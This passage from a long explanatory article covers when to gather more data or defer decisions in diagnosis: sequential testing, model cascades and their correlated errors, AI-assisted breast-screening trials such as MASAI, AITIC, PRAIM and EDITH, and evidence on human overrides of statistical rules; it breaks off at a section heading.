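The weaker test was worth nothing at 0.30 because the clinic could run it only once. While working on the inspection of military supplies in the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for deciding after each observation whether to stop or take another.

The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a result is among ill people than among healthy ones. For the weaker test, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a positive result and 1/9 for a negative one. Wald's procedure multiplies the ratios together as results arrive. If the clinic will accept false alarms in a share α of healthy people and misses in a share β of ill people, it reports disease when the product reaches

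(1 − β)/α

and clears the patient when the product falls to β/(1 − α). With both shares at 2%, the limits are 49 and 1/49. One positive result gives 9 and two give 81, while a positive and a negative cancel out. The clinic therefore stops as soon as one kind of result is two ahead. For the patient at 0.30, that means a final probability of 0.97 or 0.005, and either one settles the case.

The procedure gives the wrong answer for 1.2% of patients and takes 2.4 tests on average. A clinic that ran a fixed number of tests and followed the majority would need five tests to do as well. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. With the losses above, the series is worth running if each test adds less than about 0.6 to the loss, even though the first test alone would not lower the expected loss. These figures assume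 that the tests err independently. If a medicine in the patient's blood distorts the result, testing the same sample again will probably repeat the mistake.

### Which measurement to buy next

A clinic with several tests must also decide which to run first, a problem called active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) describes a system that looks at the results so far and either takes another measurement or stops and predicts, aiming to minimize the sum of prediction loss and measurement cost. Finding the best plan means considering every order of tests and every possible result, which is usually too much to compute, so many systems look only one step ahead. They estimate the benefit of each remaining test, averaged over its possible results, subtract its cost, and run the test with the highest net benefit. They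 stop when no test is worth its cost.

A system that plans only one step ahead would never begin the series of weak tests. It would also skip a measurement whose only use is to show which other measurement matters for a given patient. Aronsson and colleagues use this example to explain why the choice should differ between patients. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) gives further examples in which always taking the most informative measurement is not the best plan.

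The "most informative" test is usually the one expected to reduce entropy the most, but it may not be the most useful to the patient. For the patient at 0.30, the weaker blood test removes about half the entropy, but she goes to the specialist whatever the result. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) weighs information gain against the 2026 Medicare price of each panel of tests. These prices are realistic, but a clinic with fixed referral thresholds should also check that at least one possible result would move the patient across a threshold. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) points out that a biopsy or nuclear imaging can be dangerous or uncomfortable, so the clinic should consider more than price.

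### Taking the picture again

Sometimes it is enough to give the classifier a better copy of a measurement it already has. The clinic in *Association between albuminuria and prevalent diabetic retinopathy in type 2 diabetes* repeated photographs of the retina when their quality was poor, and used drops to widen the pupil only when a patient needed them. This order is sensible because a second photograph takes little effort.

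If the problem is in the eye itself, a second photograph won't help and the patient needs a different examination. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not read the images of 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 eyes had a cataract, which clouds the lens. Cataracts may be a much smaller problem elsewhere. They spoiled only 4 of 1,996 images in *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*.

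The program must also recognise a bad image. The one tested on the 686 eyes declined only four, none with a cataract, so it graded all 21 cataract eyes that people had found unreadable. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports on a program that was too strict. It declined 947 of 4,537 images as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders declined 596, so the graders must have been able to read at least 351 of the images it declined. A clinic using such a program should have a person check each declined image before asking the patient to come back.

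### Cascades and what they save

A clinic that can't get more data can run another algorithm on the data it has. In a cascade, each algorithm passes its uncertain cases to the next, usually a costlier one. Suppose the cheap algorithm costs 1 per scan and the costly one 10. If the cheap one reads all 10,000 scans and passes on 1,000, the total is 20,000, compared with 100,000 for running the costly one on every scan. A cascade of two algorithms costs c₁ + d × c₂ per case, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second algorithms and d is the share of cases passed on. It saves money if d is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 90% in this example.

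*Conformal Cascade* (2026) reports a cascade of language models that went past this limit. On one benchmark, the small model was so uncertain that it passed every question to the larger model, and the cascade had to run both each time. It was also less accurate than the larger model alone (45.7% compared with 51.0%) because it used a cautious rule for choosing the final answer. A different rule would have avoided the loss of accuracy, but the cascade would still have run both models on every question.

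As with Dr Reyes and Dr Lind, the effect on accuracy depends on which scans the second algorithm gets wrong. Suppose it would get 400 of the 10,000 scans wrong. If only 40 of those errors are among the 1,000 scans passed on, the cascade makes 240 errors in all, fewer than either algorithm alone. If 250 of them are, the cascade makes 450 errors, more than the second algorithm alone.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives the general formula:

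cascade error = (1 − d)e₁ + d × e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, D is 1 when the first algorithm passes a case on, and E₁ and E₂ are 1 when the first and second algorithms are wrong, respectively. The first two terms give the error from passing on cases at random, 4.9% in the example. The covariances measure how strongly each algorithm's errors are concentrated in the cases passed on. In the bad scenario, the first algorithm's covariance lowers the error by 2.5 points, but the second's raises it by 2.1.

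The same paper tested cascades on difficult mathematics questions. If delays are ignored, the large model alone generally did better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade whose first model was less accurate than an alternative but much better at judging its own answers. The researchers suggest that avoiding cascades may be preferable in medical diagnosis, where they estimate the cost of an error at about $333. That figure is based on malpractice payments and leaves out most of the harm to patients, so the true cost is probably higher, which strengthens their point. However, the test used only 250 questions per cascade, none of them medical.

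### When low confidence is a poor reason to pass a case on

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rule for deferring to an expert also applies to a cascade, with a second algorithm in the expert's place. Most cascades decide when to defer using only the first algorithm's confidence. The paper finds that this works well when the second algorithm is a good generalist, but identifies three situations where it fails.

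The first algorithm's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases to pass on when the second algorithm is a specialist. In one experiment, researchers paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained on every available dog photograph but only 2% or 4% of the others. Passing on the photographs with low confidence sent the specialist many that weren't of dogs. Confidence also failed when the training labels contained mistakes. When the researchers gave some classes random labels, both algorithms did badly on those classes, so passing the cases on was a waste. A third failure occurred when classes that had been rare in training became as common as the others. The larger algorithm did better on these classes, but the first one's confidence didn't identify them reliably.

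To fix this, they trained a small extra network on the first algorithm's outputs to predict when the second would be right and the first wrong. This improved accuracy in all three situations. The method needs care, because in one test with a less specialised second algorithm, the extra network fitted chance patterns in its training data and failed on new images.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the first model's confidence. *Gatekeeper* (2025) retrains the small model to focus on easy cases and leave the hard ones to the large model, but its experiments mainly compare this with a single untuned model. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibrating confidence before comparing a small and a large model leads to better choices between them. Most of this research used clean data, so *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) tests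 cascades on corrupted inputs.

Some small language models have no useful confidence to improve. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) asked three of them to score students' work and state how sure they were. Two gave informative confidence, and their cascades were not detectably less accurate than the large model. The third gave nearly the same confidence every time, and no threshold could make its cascade as accurate as the large model.

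In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested how many models a cascade should use, with eight language models and five benchmarks. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same money. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Bouchard held the budget fixed, so these results are compatible with the case for one large model. A clinic that can afford the best model for every scan may not need a cascade.

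Bouchard also simulated better confidence scores to find out why longer cascades helped so little. When the score predicted the current model's own errors with an AUROC of 0.9, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared at the same AUROC when the score also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because the cascade then passed on questions that the later models got wrong too.

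### Why a second algorithm repeats the first one's errors

Two algorithms trained on the same scans can make the same errors, because they learn from the same wrong labels, have no examples of the same rare diseases, and can't use information that the scans don't contain. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found highly correlated errors between random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees in different ways. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) studied programs that outline structures in medical scans and found that those built on models from the same release made more of their errors in the same places.

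Buying another company's model may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies. People's errors seem to be less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

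Averaging models' answers doesn't remove an error they share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), up to 15 models made rough numerical estimates. If their biases had been independent, combining the models would have reduced the bias nearly fourfold, but on two of four data sets it did not shrink at all.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cascades for grading written work, in which a cheap classifier passes its uncertain verdicts to a language model. When the classifier was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes by the human graders. A cascade wouldn't pass on such confident verdicts, but the result shows that agreement between two algorithms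 is weak evidence that both are right. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the cascades were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single program. Their main benefit was saving money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifier.

### Which fallback for which rejection

A second algorithm helps most when it uses information the first one lacked, such as a different measurement, better labels or training data from other patients. The right fallback therefore depends on why the classifier rejected the case.

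| Reason for the rejection | What can resolve it | What probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap on these measurements | A new measurement, or an expert with other information | Another algorithm using the same measurements |
| The model is too simple | A more flexible algorithm | A repeat of the same scan |
| The training labels contain mistakes | An expert, or an algorithm trained on corrected labels | An algorithm trained on the same labels |
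| The disease or type of patient was missing from the training data | An expert who knows it, or an algorithm trained on such cases | A larger algorithm trained on the same cases |
| The image is blurred or the scanner is faulty | A new image, after any repair | Another algorithm reading the old image |
| Something in the patient blocks the view | A different kind of examination | A new image of the same kind |

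Separate scores for ambiguity (the first three rows) and novelty (the last three) narrow the choice, but they don't show whether the classes overlap or the model is too simple. To check, the clinic can run a more flexible algorithm on declined scans that have confirmed diagnoses and that neither algorithm has seen in training. If the new algorithm gets many more of them right, the old model was probably too simple. If it does no better, the classes may overlap, and the clinic should look for a new measurement. Faulty training labels would produce the same result, so someone should recheck a sample of them before the clinic pays for a new test.

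## What happened when screening programmes let AI sort the cases?

Several teams have tested AI in working breast-screening programmes, whereas the CoDoC tests relied on replayed readings. European programmes normally use double reading, a uniform procedure in which two radiologists read every mammogram, but the new designs change who reads which mammograms.

| Study | Scans the program rates low-risk | Scans it rates high-risk |
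|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| AITIC, Spain | No human reader | Two radiologists |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| EDITH, UK, sorting group | One expert | Two experts |
| EDITH, UK, second-reader group | One expert and the program | One expert and the program |

Only the Spanish design let the program decide any cases itself. The other designs leave every decision to people.

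### MASAI: one reader or two

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. At four sites in south-west Sweden, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For the riskiest 1%, the radiologists were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

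Radiologists could also see the program's score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the program marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without these marks. This order offers some protection against automation bias, although a low score could still make a reader less careful. The program failed to process 342 scans, which went to standard reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
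|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and its screening found 76 more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. But judging the screening also requires counting the cancers it missed, which takes longer.

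### Why MASAI didn't prove that fewer cancers were missed

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Readers missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others were invisible or had not yet developed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

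The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, which means showing that a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. To prove a reduction, it would have had to be below 1, the value for no difference. The data fit anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives the same result in absolute terms. Among 100,000 women, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers with AI, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

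The result was only just within the margin. The two rates correspond to 82 and 93 interval cancers, and two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval just past 1.20. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as in MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% in the AI group, more than chance would easily explain, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity can rise even though the result for interval cancers is uncertain, because it also depends on how many cancers screening finds. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the extra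 cancers found at screening.

Detecting those extra cancers is useful only if finding them early helps the women who have them. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, yet the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Detecting cancers that would never cause harm is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they don't need.

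The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They also found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. Gommers and colleagues also reported fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but these are descriptive counts and don't prove a difference.

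MASAI is good evidence that this whole procedure can replace standard double reading without a large loss of safety. It is weaker evidence for sorting, because the AI group not only had one reader instead of two for most scans but also had the program's marks to help those readers. The marks might have produced all the extra detections. With the same help, one radiologist per scan might have done equally well, even for the top tenth, and two radiologists per scan might have found still more cancers.

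An expert commenting in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* notes that the trial used one program, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, all in Sweden. The trial also lacked data on ethnicity, so it can't show whether the procedure works equally well for different ethnic groups.

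### AITIC: no human reader for low-risk scans

The Spanish trial went further by testing a strategy in which scans the program rated low-risk counted as normal without anyone looking at them (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening*). Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. Since those scans still had two readers each, the 63.6% fall in workload suggests that the program cleared about two thirds of the scans by itself.

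This is close to a reject option with a lopsided rejection zone. The program decides the cases it rates least likely to show cancer and passes on all the others, even those it rates very likely to show it. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides, is therefore about two thirds, and all its own errors are missed cancers.

AITIC used a paired design, in which the researchers applied both strategies to the mammograms of the same 31,301 women. A paired trial can detect smaller differences in what the strategies find than a trial that assigns each woman to one strategy, where one group may have more cancers than the other by chance. It is less suited to comparing interval cancers. If one strategy finds a woman's cancer, she gets treatment, so nobody can observe what would have happened to her under the other.

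The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading, an increase of 15.2% (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%). It also recalled 14.8% more women (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%) and failed the non-inferiority test for recall. The evidence that recalls increased is strong, because the whole interval lies above zero. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly states that the increase met the test.

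Whether the increase in recalls is acceptable depends on how bad a recall is compared with finding a cancer late. At these rates, the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found about 31 more cancers, or one for every seven extra recalls. Standard reading found one for every seven or eight recalls, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the ordinary ones. But nearly 190 more women had further tests and turned out not to have cancer.

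The results also varied with the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, detection and recalls stayed about the same. Workload fell by 62.1% with mammography and 65.5% with tomosynthesis. A clinic that uses tomosynthesis might therefore reduce its workload without increasing recalls, but it probably wouldn't detect more cancers.

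Elías-Cabot and colleagues' overall detection rate doesn't show whether it is safe to leave scans unread. The total could rise even if the program missed some cancers among the scans it cleared, as long as its help with the other scans uncovered more. A clinic considering this design should ask for the number of cancers among the cleared scans, including those that appear later as interval cancers. If the program clears the scans of 20,000 women and 10 of them turn out to have cancer, its selective error is 0.05%, but that figure is low mainly because cancer is rare. A program that cleared 20,000 women at random would miss about 126 of the cancers that standard reading would have found, so the 10 are best compared with that number.

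### From decision referral to PRAIM

In 2022, before these trials reported, Leibig and colleagues in Germany proposed a design with two thresholds, called "decision referral". The program decides the scans it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. It can both clear normal scans and flag cancers that a radiologist might miss. In tests on past mammograms, the program and radiologist together did better than a radiologist alone, even though the program alone did worse.

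*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which compared double reading with and without AI support among 463,094 women in working clinics in Germany. The program labelled some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every scan, and people made the decisions. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

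PRAIM's results suggest that AI can help radiologists find more cancers even when it doesn't reduce the number of readers. This makes it more plausible that the extra detections in MASAI came from AI's help with reading scans. But PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the program. If they used it more often for certain kinds of scan, that could explain part of the difference. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but only random assignment would also have dealt with unknown ones.

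### Sorting by risk and rejecting for doubt

MASAI gave extra readers to the scans most likely to show cancer, whereas a reject option passes on the most doubtful ones. In screening, these are mostly the same scans, because cancer is so rare that even a suspicious scan usually comes from a healthy woman.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. For a rough calculation, suppose that screening finds 60 cancers among 10,000 women and that a tenth of the scans score 10. About 52 of the cancers are then among the 1,000 scans with the top score, or one in 19. The other 8 are among the remaining 9,000, fewer than one in 1,000. Whether a woman has cancer is therefore much less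 certain in the top tenth than in the rest, even though most women in the top tenth are healthy.

On the same numbers, it makes sense to assign second readings by risk. Suppose a tenth of the cancers in any group are found only by the second reader. If every scan is read twice, the 1,000 second readings in the highest-risk group add about 5 cancers, and the other 9,000 add less than one in total.

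Sorting by risk and sorting by doubt treat the highest-risk scans differently. Suppose one scan has a 95% probability of cancer and another has 40%. Sorting by risk sends both to a second reader, or gives priority to the 95% scan. Sorting by doubt gives priority to the 40% scan, because the 95% probability is already high enough to justify recalling the woman. MASAI took a step towards sorting by doubt by instructing readers to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the program was obviously wrong.

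Novel scans are a more serious difference because the program may give an unfamiliar tumour a low score. In MASAI, such a scan would have had one reader, who could see that score. Under AITIC's AI strategy, it could have had none. A separate novelty check could send the scan to two readers regardless of its risk score. MASAI's closest equivalent was its handling of the 342 scans that the software failed to process, but an error message is easier to notice than a confident wrong score.

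The Norwegian study also shows the limits of AI sorting for cancers that screening misses. Only 45.0% of interval cancers had scored 10 at screening, so more than half would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. If the tumour was invisible on the mammogram, a second reader might not have helped, and a different test, such as ultrasound or MRI, would be the more useful fallback.

A software update can change how the program sorts cases even if the rule stays the same. With a newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers that did so barely changed, at 44.5%. The update should direct second readings better, but a clinic that installs it isn't using quite the procedure that MASAI tested.

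### AI as a reader of every scan

Instead of sorting cases, a screening service can have one radiologist and one AI program read every scan, or keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested these designs in an ordinary screening population. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes it as a paired non-inferiority study in which one commercial program read the same scans as the radiologists. According to the headline, AI did about as well as standard double reading.

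*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the third-reader version, in which the radiologists didn't see the program's results. A scan that the program scored above a fixed limit went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This combination did better than two radiologists alone, but it can't reduce the number of readings, since both radiologists still read every scan.

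In 2026, British researchers compared Google's AI with human readers of breast scans, using data from 175,000 women. O'Hare reports in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists in detecting cancer in breast scans*, published by Imperial College London, that the AI found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. In one part of the research, it cut reading time by almost a third. Such results strengthen the case for both designs, because a better program can replace a second reader more safely and sort scans more accurately.

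Replacing the second reader with AI takes slightly fewer initial human readings than MASAI's sorting. For 10,000 women, it takes 10,000 readings, while sorting takes 11,000 if a tenth of the scans get two readers. But each scan where the program's result differs from the radiologist's needs another opinion. If replacing the second reader leads to over 1,000 more of these extra opinions than sorting does, it takes more work overall. Which design takes less work depends on the program's threshold for flagging a scan as suspicious, which the clinic can adjust.

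The two designs handle most low-risk scans in much the same way: one radiologist reads the scan, and the program doesn't flag it. They differ mainly on high-risk scans, where the uniform design counts the program's result as a second reading and sends disagreements to an arbiter, while the sorting design adds a second radiologist. The radiologist may also see the program's result at a different time. In a sorting system, the score can be available before the radiologist looks at the scan, whereas the result from a program used as a second reader can be withheld until the radiologist has decided.

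The trials reported so far can't show which of these designs is better. MASAI and AITIC compared AI sorting with two radiologists reading every scan without AI, so the groups differed in both routing and technology. MASAI's 29% rise in detection can't be fairly compared with ScreenTrustCAD's results either, because the trials had different women, AI programs and recall thresholds. A fair test would randomly assign women at the same clinics to AI sorting or to AI as a reader of every scan, using the same AI program for both.

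### EDITH: both designs in one trial

The British trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) includes both designs and may be the first trial to do so. Its entry in the public trial register ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes a plan covering 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Each centre will use one AI program, chosen at random from those approved for the trial, and will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three groups.

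In the control group, two experts read each mammogram. In the second-reader group, an expert reads first and the program then checks for cancers the expert may have missed. In the sorting group, the program first rates each scan's risk. One expert then reads the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, all with access to the rating. A third expert or a panel settles disagreements in every group, and also reviews any scan in the sorting group that the program rates very likely to show cancer.

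Even in the uniform group, two experts will read the mammogram if the program can't, for example because the woman has breast implants. The researchers will still count her in her assigned group, as the MASAI researchers did when their software couldn't process a scan. This makes the comparison more realistic, because a clinic that adopts AI will have to deal with those scans too.

The EDITH trial has two main measures, cancers found and women recalled. Its researchers regard one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers and made 1.5 more recalls per 1,000, so similar results could meet both standards. AITIC's AI strategy found one more cancer per 1,000 but recalled about seven more women, over three times EDITH's limit. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) warns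 women that AI may lead to more recalls. Women who don't want AI to examine their scans can opt out and have two experts read them.

In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had begun at Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and was due to continue for three years. The first analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled. A full count of interval cancers is unlikely before late 2032, because British women are normally screened every three years.

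The registered plan compares each AI group with the control group, not with the other AI group. If both do better than standard reading, that alone won't show which is better. The difference between a gain of 1.3 cancers per 1,000 in one group and 0.9 in the other could easily be due to chance, even if only the first gain was statistically significant.

The researchers could still compare the two AI groups directly, because the groups are formed at random and both use the same program at any given centre. With about 220,000 women in each group and 7 cancers found per 1,000, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 per 1,000. In practice, the difference would have to be somewhat larger to give the same chance of detection, because women who attend on the same clinic day share the same readers and equipment. If the researchers add this comparison to their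 plan before seeing any results, nobody could suspect them of choosing it because the answer looked interesting.

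## Do people's exceptions improve on a rule applied to everyone?

Most people who make exceptions to a good statistical rule seem to get worse results than the rule would have got alone. A minority do better, and people can also help when the information given to the rule is wrong. Such overrides differ from the extra readings in the screening trials. The study designs fixed in advance which scans got an extra reader, whereas a person who overrides an algorithm sees its output and chooses when to depart from it.

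### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. People can supply the facts in both methods. For example, a psychiatrist's impression of how hostile a patient is can go into a formula as a number from 1 to 5.

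Meehl found about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, and in all of them the formula did at least as well. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with a careful and even-handed analysis of how clinicians reason.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the later studies, all of them on human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and put the clinicians' share of wins at no more than 5%. Grove and Meehl attributed the clinicians' wins to a mixture of chance and extra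 information that the clinicians had. But clinicians also had extra information in most of the studies they didn't win.

In roughly half of the studies, it made little difference whether a person or a formula combined the facts. A formula that only matches the clinicians may still be the better choice because it is cheaper. But these studies compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't test a doctor who sees the formula's answer, follows it for most patients and departs from it for a few.

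### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare in the data that the formula gives them no weight, but anyone can see that he will probably stay at home.

Few real exceptions are as good as the one for the broken leg. The injury is easy to verify, it almost settles the question by itself, and the formula leaves it out. A doctor's feeling that a patient "looks unwell" may also add information the formula lacks, but it is hard to verify and seldom settles the question.

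People's exceptions to a program's yes-or-no decisions reduce errors only if the program was wrong in more than half of the cases they override. Overriding the program means giving the opposite answer, which corrects its errors but turns its correct answers into errors. The program in the earlier example gets 500 of 10,000 scans wrong. If a radiologist overrides it on 200 scans, more than 100 of them must be among those 500 for the overrides to reduce errors.

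| Share of the 200 on which the program was wrong | Errors corrected | New errors | Total errors on 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 680 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 580 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 380 |

In the 5% row, she does no better than picking scans at random. In the 30% row, she is six times as good as chance at finding the program's mistakes, but she still adds 80 errors.

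The 50% limit applies when all errors are equally bad. With the earlier losses of 100 for a missed disease and 10 for a false alarm, changing "clear" to "disease" is worthwhile if more than about 9% of the patients whose result is changed are ill, while changing "disease" to "clear" is worthwhile only if more than about 91% of them are healthy. A clinic could therefore reasonably let its doctors add patients to the recall list freely but make it hard to take anyone off.

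### Why people make too many exceptions

Every case has some unusual detail, so someone looking for a reason to make an exception can nearly always find one. People also rarely learn which of their exceptions were mistakes. A manager who turns down an applicant never sees how well that applicant would have done the job, so a false belief about what makes a good worker can last for years.

Another problem is inconsistency, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. One judge may be stricter than another with everyone, or only with certain kinds of defendant. The same judge might also decide the same case differently on another day.

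Noise adds to error even if it averages out to zero. For a set of estimates of the same quantity,

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%. A formula that always says 36% has a squared error of 36. A doctor who says 20% on half of her days and 40% on the others is right on average, but her squared error is 100.

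Averaging the estimates of several independent people reduces noise. With three such doctors, the average squared error falls to 33, slightly below the formula's. This supports having several people judge every case, such as two radiologists reading every scan. Averaging doesn't help when a single person overrides a formula, because the formula has no noise and the override adds that person's noise.

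### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had begun using an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire the person they preferred.

The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer, so the test clearly contained useful information.

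An exception meant hiring a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red one over a yellow or green one. The researchers counted every such pair and divided by the largest number possible in that pool. For example, if a manager has 10 green and 10 yellow applicants and hires four greens and one yellow, the manager has put the yellow ahead of six greens. That makes 6 exceptions out of a possible 50, or 12%. The average rate was 22%.

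Among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired worse workers. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The test also helped less in places where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 25% in a place with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

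To check whether these managers had only weak green applicants to choose from, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions raised it, as they might have if managers had been accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

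The researchers couldn't see job offers, so if every green applicant refused an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the study counted this as an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this sequence is less likely to have happened. The researchers also didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so some other difference between managers could explain the result. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful when the job is complex or the manager will work with the person hired.

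### Judges who overrode a risk score

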